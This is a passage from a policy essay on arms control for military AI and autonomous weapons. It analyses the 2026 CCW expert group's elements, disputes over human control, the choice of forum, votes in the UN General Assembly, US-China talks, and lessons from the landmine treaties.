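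This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve individual operations. It does not show that a supplier must sell for every purpose, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. If a limit is important enough to keep, a legislature should put it into law, so that it binds every supplier and does not depend on one executive's conscience.

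Secrecy further weakens the limits that suppliers set. Anthropic could have kept both of its prohibitions and never known whether the Pentagon was breaking them. Somebody with a security clearance has to check, perhaps an inspector who reports to the legislature. The inspector could start with the risk scores that the government version of Claude already records. Rival states would see even less, because they cannot read a classified contract, and the supplier and the government could change it without telling them. A supplier's promise will therefore do little to ease a security dilemma.

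### Researchers and arms control

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want individual AI researchers to play a leading role in arms control. They argue that diplomats have no agreed definition of the dangerous AI abilities they would limit and no reliable way to check for them. Scientists gave nuclear negotiators similar help. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, and specialists developed a neutron detector that could do it.

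One proposal is to study which parts of a system, such as its weights, code, training data or logs, rivals could inspect without learning too much. Researchers could also study whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks of military AI specifically, and how systems built by adversaries could cooperate. They could also try to identify when people in a command system have lost real influence over its decisions, which may happen too gradually for anyone to notice. One model for this work is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

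Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the project could fail. Openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy, some scholars think arms control cannot change the conflicts of interest behind a rivalry, and the major powers currently show little willingness to reveal how their military AI works. Fujimoto and Benz argue that these obstacles make the research more urgent. Their argument is convincing for research into inspection methods, which would be useful even if a treaty took decades. It is less convincing as a reason for AI researchers to lead negotiations, since they can understand how a model works without knowing what a rival government would accept in return for limiting it.

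Many of the companies that employ researchers sell to armed forces, but researchers do not always side with their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although both companies compete with it for Pentagon contracts. Negotiators could likewise seek technical advice from named individuals who speak for themselves and disclose who pays them, including university and government scientists who have no product to sell.

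## Deciding what the rules should cover

Technical advice is most useful when negotiators have wording to apply it to. They have had some since 4 September 2026, when the GGE adopted by consensus the report of its three years of talks, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The elements are not binding, because the group's mandate left open what kind of instrument they might become. But the United States, Russia and China all accepted them, so they show what the main military powers will agree to in writing.

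### The definition of an autonomous weapon

The report offers a "characterization" instead of a definition, which leaves states free to revise it later. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the wording. A system falls within it when it meets all of these conditions:

- it combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together";
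- the combination is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target;
- the engagement can result in loss of life;
- nobody operating the system intervenes.

Small changes in wording have changed which weapons are covered. In November 2024, the group provisionally agreed on wording that covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and engage it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The final text covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, which excludes a weapon that only attacks what a person has selected.

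Earlier drafts also required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon needs them to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. Parts can "operate together" much more loosely. In a network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, another may confirm what it is, and whichever launcher is free may fire. The next strike may use a different combination. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and warns that states might have to review sensors and analytical software as weapons merely because they could supply data to an autonomous one.

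In den Bosch put his reading of the rest of the wording on record a few hours before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the wording applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers built them for. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that officers have picked out. If officers instead give the weapon a class of targets, such as tanks, and it works out which objects to strike, it still counts as autonomous.

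A state could abuse an exception for specific groups of targets by counting every vehicle in a valley as one group. One sign of abuse would be that a government reports few autonomous weapons while its manufacturers advertise the models it left out as able to choose their own targets.

The reference to loss of life also caused concern. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted states to drop the word "lethal". The chair's interpretation covers a weapon that could kill, even if its owner only uses it against empty vehicles. A device that could injure people but not kill them may not be covered.

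### What changed between December and September

The baseline for comparison is *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the chair's working draft of 18 December 2025. Many of its prohibitions restated existing law. For example, armed forces may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering, and may not aim them at civilians. The draft went beyond existing law in describing how people should keep control of the weapons and how states should test and review them.

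The final report still covers all these subjects, but in less detail. In the week after its adoption, states told a preparatory meeting what they thought it lacked. The table draws on their statements, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and on documents from the last months of the talks.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
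|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | A ban on using them | No such ban, according to Brazil |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Changes that a system makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
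| Changes that people make to an existing weapon | A new review if they significantly affect its targeting or effects | Absent, according to France; the United States says there was too little time to agree |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | The limit had gone by July |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Absent, according to Cuba and Panama |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a session at which In den Bosch explained why the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was removed. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the subject to future negotiations. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

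A requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable was also dropped at a late stage. Brazil said that every earlier draft had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. The July draft did, but the December draft does not use those words. Traceability would have been particularly useful in a case like that of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, where the US military said it could not tell whether AI had played a part.

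France found "clear prohibitions" in the report, while Cuba regretted that prohibitions had disappeared. Both may be describing the same paragraphs, since some governments count a restatement of existing law as a prohibition and others consider it an empty gesture. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the text doesn't reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

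The report's testing provision requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. An earlier version would have required states to ensure that people actually understood this. In den Bosch changed the wording because understanding is hard to guarantee. The change makes a large practical difference because a state could now comply by providing a clear manual, even if no officer had read it.

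The rule on legal reviews may have become slightly firmer. December's draft said that states "should" conduct them, and by the last day the draft seems to have said "must". But many states already had this duty. As Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to review new weapons. Requiring another review after a major change would have been more useful, because a software update can make an ordinary weapon autonomous.

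The accountability provisions have a similar weakness. The December draft said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and that states must be able to investigate incidents and act on the results. The final report still covers accountability, but France says that states have yet to work out how to apply it in practice. A government can sincerely accept that a person is always responsible without keeping the records needed to identify that person.

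### What counts as human control

December's draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates describe the September report as requiring "control and human judgement", where "human" describes only the judgement. The new wording helps governments that regard limits set before a mission as sufficient control, although it probably does not mean that a machine may control itself.

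Turkey, Italy, Russia and Cuba all joined the consensus, but they hold different views on human control. Turkey says the text does not demand constant direct control at every phase. On that reading, using a drone that searches an area for two hours and attacks any tank it finds could be acceptable if a person had authorised the mission's limits. Italy says that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", which also seems to allow this use. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own methods. Cuba asked for meaningful judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, and many campaigners would want a person to be able to judge each attack.

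The ambiguity helped governments agree, but a commander cannot follow an ambiguous rule. If one army takes "control" to mean approving each strike and its rival takes it to mean drawing a box on a map, each may accuse the other of cheating while both believe they are complying. Negotiators could discover such a disagreement early by asking each government whether it would allow the two-hour search, and on what conditions. They should worry if governments refuse to answer.

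Precision also matters for legal reasons. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate at the final session argued that human control is necessary for deciding who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon results in a violation. A court would struggle to blame anyone for a strike that nobody had enough control to prevent.

### What the Red Cross wants to add

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed two additions. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The proposal would not ban every weapon that kills people, since one that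 recognises tanks could still strike a tank with its crew inside.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, but a sensor may not detect either condition. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary, and to criminals and terrorists.

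Its other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location or how they are being used. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be taking people to work. A tank is unlikely to change status in this way, so a weapon restricted to such targets is much less likely to hit something that has become civilian in the hour since launch.

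The final report appears to meet neither request. Neither was among the main changes In den Bosch presented on 3 September, and the later complaints were about deletions. In December the ICRC was still calling on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems (*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, 2026).

A practical objection to the second proposal is that armies move much of their ammunition and fuel in ordinary lorries. These are lawful targets because of their use, so the proposal would bar autonomous weapons from attacking them. Ukraine already attacks supply convoys with AI-guided drones, and a government in its position would be giving up a valuable capability. It could still use drones whose operators choose which lorries to attack.

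### States that want no new duties

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. It wants every "must" in the text to refer only to duties a state already has, which for Turkey excludes those under Additional Protocol I, a treaty it has not joined. It also said the work should not lead to a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

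The US position is less restrictive. Its statement to the preparatory meeting asked for clarification of existing law and did not call for any new prohibition. The United States praised the characterization and the paragraphs on control and human judgement, and wants further work on how existing law applies and when states should review modified systems. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice, partly to build confidence.

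There is a reasonable case for this view, since the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians does not depend on the technology, and a detailed rule about today's software may soon be out of date. India added that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies. However, existing law sets no specific limit on how long or how far a drone may search on its own. If each government decides these limits privately, they can permit very different weapons under the same law. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" for this reason.

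### Bans, limits on use and required procedures

A **ban on a class of weapon** gives the clearest rule. It can cover development and possession as well as use, and an army that never buys a weapon cannot misuse it in an emergency. A ban works best when the weapon is physically distinct. The same AI-guided drone might attack tanks with one target profile and people with another, so a soldier could turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one by loading a file. A ban also rules out any good uses the weapon may have.

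**Limits on use** let armies keep a weapon but restrict how they use it. December's draft listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. Suppose that a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in every 200 for a military one, and that it examines 50 civilian vehicles an hour. It will make two such mistakes on average in an eight-hour search and 0.5 in a two-hour search. A smaller area should also reduce mistakes if it contains less civilian traffic. Allowing only one strike would prevent a second mistake from destroying another vehicle, although it would not make the software more accurate.

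These numbers are invented, but the example shows why one limit is a poor substitute for another. A two-hour search of a city may be more dangerous than a day-long search of the open sea. Limits are also easy to relax, because an officer may be able to change eight hours to eighty on a screen. If officers keep raising the limits from one operation to the next without new tests, the limits probably no longer restrain them.

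A rule can set a **required procedure** for states to follow before and during deployment, such as testing the weapon, reviewing its legality, training its users and investigating accidents. Such a rule can cover technologies nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is that the state usually judges its own work, so there is reason to doubt a review process that never rejects or restricts a weapon.

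Most governments that want a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Whether a weapon is banned or regulated should depend on whether restrictions could make it acceptable. A time limit will not solve the problem if a weapon's sensor cannot reliably recognise surrender in any setting, but limiting the search area may be enough for a weapon that is dangerous mainly because it searches too widely.

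### Three systems

Testing a rule against particular weapons is a good way to find its gaps. During the final session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops where delegates worked through realistic scenarios, according to the UNODA meeting page.

A state might argue that a ship's missile defence, such as a close-in gun, falls outside the characterization because it kills nobody when it shoots down a missile. The chair's reading makes this hard to argue if the gun can also identify, select and hit a crewed aircraft without an operator intervening. Such a gun is capable of a lethal engagement, even if it is normally used against missiles. The argument is stronger for an interceptor that can only engage uncrewed objects.

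A missile-defence gun could easily comply with the rules if they covered it. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that users of existing missile defences are usually nearby, so they can see when circumstances change and switch the system off. The target profiles are also simple and fixed. The gun would meet both of the Red Cross's additions, because missiles are military by nature and it does not target people. The main danger is misidentification, as when the Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. Realistic testing and a new review after each major software change would therefore help more than a ban.

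The dispute centres on drones that hunt vehicles. Suppose an officer gives such a drone a map square, a two-hour limit, a list of military vehicles and permission to strike twice. The drone identifies vehicles that match the list and attacks without further approval. It falls within the characterization because the officer has chosen a class of targets rather than a specific group. If the officer had picked out one particular convoy, the exception might apply.

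A state that accepts indirect control would say the officer has exercised it through the settings. Whether that is enough depends on what else is in the square. In open country behind a front line, the officer may have good reason to expect only military traffic. Near a town, the officer could not know what the drone would encounter in its second hour. The proposed ban on targeting people would not prohibit the drone, even though its strikes would kill drivers. The limit to objects that are military by nature would allow it to strike a tank but not a borrowed delivery van full of ammunition, so its software would have to exclude the van from its target list.

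Software that only recommends targets is outside the characterization because it cannot engage them, and a person intervenes before a weapon fires. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), similarly separates autonomous weapons from software that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot act on them. An army could therefore comply with every element in the report while its officers approved a recommended target every 20 seconds. International humanitarian law would still apply to each strike, but the new elements would add no further restrictions.

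Maven and Lavender fall into this gap. The gap also lets armies get around the rules, because the characterization does not specify how much thought counts as "intervention".

The text could still cover the software if an army connected it directly to a weapon, because on Sari's broad reading the software, the sensors and the drone would then be operating together. An army can add or remove that connection without changing the software. A rule for decision-support systems would have to concern the human review. It might set a minimum review time for each target, require evidence from a source independent of the database, and make the officer record a reason for approval. States could add such a rule to a future instrument, but they would have to word it separately from the rules on autonomous weapons.

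### Protecting civilians and reassuring rivals

Rules that protect civilians do not necessarily make rival states feel safer. The Red Cross proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, but these include the radars, warships and missile launchers that states depend on for their defence. A swarm that could destroy all of a country's mobile missile launchers without harming any civilians would satisfy the Red Cross's proposals but still threaten the country's second-strike capability.

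If only a software setting limits where and for how long a drone can operate, a rival has to plan for the possibility that the drone's owner will change it. A physical limit, such as short range, would reassure the rival more, although civilians near the launch site might be no safer.

The paragraph that In den Bosch removed on 3 September came closest to a limit on arsenals. It covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, so it would not have reduced the stock of drones that can be used lawfully. Still, it dealt with what states make, keep and sell. Most of the remaining elements concern how states develop, review and use their weapons, which matters less to a rival planning for the worst than what weapons they have.

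Some humanitarian rules could also reduce the risk of conflict between states. A weapon with predictable effects is less likely to attack the wrong ship and start a crisis. A cap on the number of strikes may keep one mistake from becoming a battle before anyone can intervene. Testing rules could help states that would take care if they expected others to do the same, provided they can see evidence of each other's testing. The American proposal to exchange information about national practice is useful for this purpose, even though it is voluntary.

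To ease the security dilemma, negotiators would also need limits chosen for their effect on a rival. These might forbid autonomous attacks on early-warning radars and nuclear command posts, keep long-range swarms away from a border, or cap the number of launchers. Negotiators would also need to address software that recommends targets where an army connects it to long-range weapons. The CCW is poorly suited to such limits because its full title refers to weapons that are excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects, and a precise strike on a missile silo may be neither. A few nuclear-armed rivals could agree on these limits without the other parties to the CCW, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons that target people needs many more states, including those that only buy the weapons.

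## Choosing the forum and the parties

No single forum suits both a ban that needs dozens of members and a limit that two or three nuclear-armed rivals could agree on. Governments are already using or considering at least six routes:

| Route | Whom it binds | How it decides | Speed | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CCW** | Parties that accept a new protocol, if there is one | Consensus of up to 128 parties | Talks since 2014, next text due by 2028 | Autonomous weapons |
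| **UN General Assembly** | Nobody, unless it launches a treaty that states then join | Vote of up to 193 members | Weeks for a resolution, years for a treaty | Any military AI |
| **REAIM summits** | Nobody in law | Each government chooses whether to sign | A new text every year or two | Any military AI |
| **2023 Political Declaration** | Nobody in law | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Months | Any military AI |
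| **US-China talks** | The two governments, if they write down a binding agreement | Both must agree | Potentially quick | Whatever they choose, including nuclear forces |
| **Treaty among willing states** | States that join | Usually a vote if consensus fails | About 15 months in past cases | Whatever its founders choose |

### What governments wanted from the CCW

The CCW dates from 1980. States add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only those that accept it. The parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and the GGE has met since 2017. They last adopted a protocol in 2003, on the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. (Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the dates and wording in these accounts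 are more reliable than the judgements.)

After the GGE agreed on its elements in September 2026, the parties had to decide at a Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, what to do with them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee responsible, proposed allowing a year longer, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The GGE had needed the same total, 30 days, to produce only its non-binding elements.

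The United States favoured voluntary norms, Jurist reported. In September it had asked for a multi-year mandate with expert subgroups, and it later proposed taking five years. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the same meeting that the CCW was the best platform and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. But it wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". Together, these positions would keep the subject in a forum where Russia has a veto and prevent that forum from producing a treaty.

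China said in September that it supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. By November it was open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. China risked little by taking this position, since it could expect Russia and the United States to block a protocol. Britain wanted a mandate that could "command broad support" and did not join the 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate.

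France and Germany joined that call, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reported. Yet the later *Guardian* report lists both among the states that preferred a nonbinding agreement. One possible explanation is that France wanted a treaty but was willing to settle for less. In September, it said the new mandate could be one for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate all states could accept.

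### How the November mandate lost its force

The conference began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Most delegations still supported negotiating a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what then happened to the text:

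- **Thursday evening:** Square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed, surrounded every operative part. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- **Friday afternoon:** The draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- **Friday night:** This became a "protocol", and then an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements.
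- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted the final version shortly before five in the morning. The GGE will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework.

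The loss of the word "protocol" in Geneva was probably more serious than the loss of "negotiate", which campaigners concentrated on. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention as its goal. Without the word "protocol", any state in Geneva can accept two years of drafting and still refuse to be bound.

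A consensus rule gives the most power to the state most willing to end without an agreement. The majority kept making concessions because it wanted a result, while Russia only had to wait. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The other delegations could do nothing about this, whether it was true or a tactic.

They could have rejected the weak text, since they had vetoes too. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained why they didn't, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026): "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." A delegation that believes this will accept almost any text when talks run into the early morning. It would have been in a stronger position if it had had another forum ready.

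Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They have a point, because the GGE's new mandate calls for an instrument rather than only elements of one. But the United States, Russia or any other party can still stop the instrument from becoming law.

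Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. This would get around a veto on starting negotiations, but probably not a veto on adopting the protocol, because Article 8 requires states to adopt protocols the same way they adopted the original convention, which was by consensus.

### Votes in the General Assembly

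No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In November 2025 its disarmament committee, in which every member can vote, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December. The resolution asked parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish the elements of a possible instrument that its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is developing, "with a view to future negotiations".

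On 29 October 2026, the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

Some of the 163 states may not want a treaty, because an "instrument" can be nonbinding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the Review Conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Fewer states than that support leaving the CCW. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions.

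Besides encouraging the CCW, the Assembly can adopt a treaty itself when consensus talks fail. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified, and Russia has not joined. States in favour of a treaty could take a good GGE text to the Assembly in the same way in 2028, provided they have not already given up its substance in a failed attempt to reach consensus.

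The Assembly is also better suited to the security dilemma than the CCW. The 2025 resolution mentions arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, and a separate resolution covers military AI in general. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* (Pearson) takes this as a sign that the UN is moving beyond autonomous weapons. All UN members can take part in the Assembly, which matters to states outside the CCW. The exclusion of these states from some of the November talks led the Egyptian delegation to shout at the conference chair.

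### Voluntary principles

The REAIM summits have lost support among the states whose behaviour matters most. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries signed in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. In Spain in February 2026, the United States, China, Israel and Russia did not sign, according to Hiebert, and the number of signatories fell to 35.

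The text they declined was the most practical of the three. It was meant to turn the earlier principles into procedures, and it drew on a September 2025 report by a global commission of experts. The commission wanted people to be responsible for military AI at every stage, from design to use. It also recommended a permanent dialogue among states and a network of specialists to share knowledge with governments that lack it. Support may have fallen partly because this text was more specific than the earlier ones, but changes of government and policy are at least as likely an explanation.

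The US-sponsored 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy followed a similar course. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia never did. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to review the legality of new systems, test them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A voluntary declaration depends heavily on its sponsor's interest, and Pearson writes that the Trump administration has since "torpedoed" the Biden administration's efforts.

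These texts cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which the GGE's characterization leaves out. They also let willing states start quickly. If the 35 signatories adopted the same incident reports and purchasing rules, they could show that the procedures work, but they would not reassure anyone who feared the armies of states that stayed out.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were arguing over disputed draft text, the two leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

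The military part became public the next day, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is much broader than the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work, and describes it more narrowly, as covering major decisions. Almost any army could say that a person is "involved" if an officer sets a drone's search area or approves a target every 20 seconds.

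Wider tensions between the United States and China limit what the channel can achieve. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over chips and export controls remain (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A deal between the two governments therefore looks more likely than American support for a worldwide treaty.

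Two governments can discuss things that 128 cannot, including which uses of AI would make either fear for its nuclear forces. They can also trade one limit for another and keep technical details secret. But each has other rivals that their agreement would not bind. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound the United States and Russia but not China, and when the Trump administration left it in 2019, it complained about China's missiles as well as Russian cheating. A Chinese-American limit on tracking mobile missiles would raise the same problem, because it would not bind Russia or India.

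### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

In 1996, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. Canada, disappointed, invited governments to sign a complete ban in Ottawa by the end of 1997, and 122 states signed that December, 14 months after the invitation. The conference that settled the text could vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before the ban took effect. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

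Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It announced its plan in November 2006, after a CCW conference failed to start negotiations, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Britain, France and Germany joined both treaties, so this route can attract significant military powers, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

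Competition from outside also changed the CCW. In 2007, a few months into Norway's process, the United States dropped its opposition to CCW negotiations on cluster munitions. In 2011 CCW parties considered a much weaker protocol that the main military powers supported. About 50 governments, many of them parties to the ban, rejected it because they feared it would make the weapons acceptable again. They already had a treaty and did not need an agreement from the CCW, unlike the majority in Geneva in 2026.

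### What the landmine record shows

By most measures, the mine ban has worked. More than 160 states have joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though newer wars have pushed them up again. The United States never joined, but it barely used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991. Supporters credit this restraint to the stigma the treaty created, but that can only be part of the explanation, because the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed.

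The mine ban treaty's weakness became obvious after Russia, which was not a member, invaded Ukraine and laid mines on an enormous scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 that they could no longer do without mines, and by the end of February 2026 all five had left the treaty. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty, in March 2025. Ukraine could not leave the mine ban, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, and other members objected that the treaty does not allow this.

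The five states that withdrew make up only about 3 per cent of the treaty's membership, but all five are NATO members that border Russia. Norway, the only other treaty member in NATO that borders Russia, stayed. The five acted on the fear Jervis described, of being disarmed while the other side is armed, and they were among the members with the most reason to feel it. A ban that leaves out an aggressive power may hold almost everywhere except along that power's borders, where war is most likely.

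A ban on AI-guided weapons would probably be harder to sustain than the ban on mines. Many armies could give up mines in 1997 without losing much militarily, whereas demand for AI-guided drones is growing. Withdrawal could also be more alarming. A minefield cannot move, so a Finnish one threatens Russia little, but a state that left a drone treaty might deploy long-range swarms. The stigma attached to mines depended on visible victims of a recognisable weapon, but an outsider may be unable to tell whether a drone or its operator chose the target.

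Ukraine, a heavy user of AI-guided drones, provides some evidence on the other side. The *Guardian* described it as one of the states that supported a new CCW protocol or were willing to accept one. But Russia also belongs to the CCW, so this does not show that Ukraine would accept limits that Russia rejected.

### A strong treaty or a wide one

The landmine case also shows that states need not choose only one forum. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the ban, but all of them accepted the weaker CCW protocol of 1996. It requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and requires most of them either to disarm themselves or to lie in marked and guarded areas. The protocol did not prevent Russia from mining Ukraine, so it is not a substitute for the ban, but the five states that left the ban are still bound by the protocol's rules.

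A strong treaty makes sense where members would keep the rule even if their most dangerous neighbour never joined. Negotiators can test a draft by asking the governments most exposed to a state outside the treaty, such as Finland or Poland, whether they would still comply during a war. A ban on drones that hunt vehicles would probably fail this test. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might pass, because members could still use drones against tanks and have operators approve attacks on soldiers.

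If states will accept a limit only when a particular rival also accepts it, that rival has to be a party to the treaty. This applies to limits concerning early-warning radars, missile submarines and large stocks of long-range swarms. A treaty without the main military powers would do almost nothing to reduce the dangers in these areas, however strict its wording. States could agree that such a limit takes effect only when certain governments have joined, but they should keep the list short. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force, and it is still not in force.

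The case for a weak text that includes the main powers depends on whether stricter agreements can follow it. The 1996 mine protocol did not prevent a stricter treaty within two years. A text saying that existing law is enough could do more harm, because governments would cite it against later proposals. States joining a future GGE consensus should at least refuse wording that rules out stricter agreements elsewhere.

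For autonomous weapons, the most sensible course is probably to use the two years the CCW has granted while preparing to negotiate elsewhere. Governments that want a treaty could draft one now and find a host for a conference. They could also agree privately on what would make them stop waiting, such as a GGE draft at the end of 2027 with no duty that would change how any army behaves. This preparation might make the CCW more productive, as similar preparation did in 2007. South Africa's warning about division is reasonable, but it also gives the United States and Russia a reason to offer more inside the CCW.

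States should be able to tell fairly quickly if they have chosen the wrong forum. In the CCW, the sign would be another year spent on the same disputed words. Panama has proposed cutting meetings to five days a year if the GGE only repeats old discussions. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW is in trouble if its first members neither make nor buy the weapons it bans, or if drone exporters such as China, Iran, Israel and Turkey all stay away. The US-China channel should by then have produced a text that both governments publish in the same terms, and named officials who meet even when their leaders are quarrelling over chips.

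## Checking that states comply

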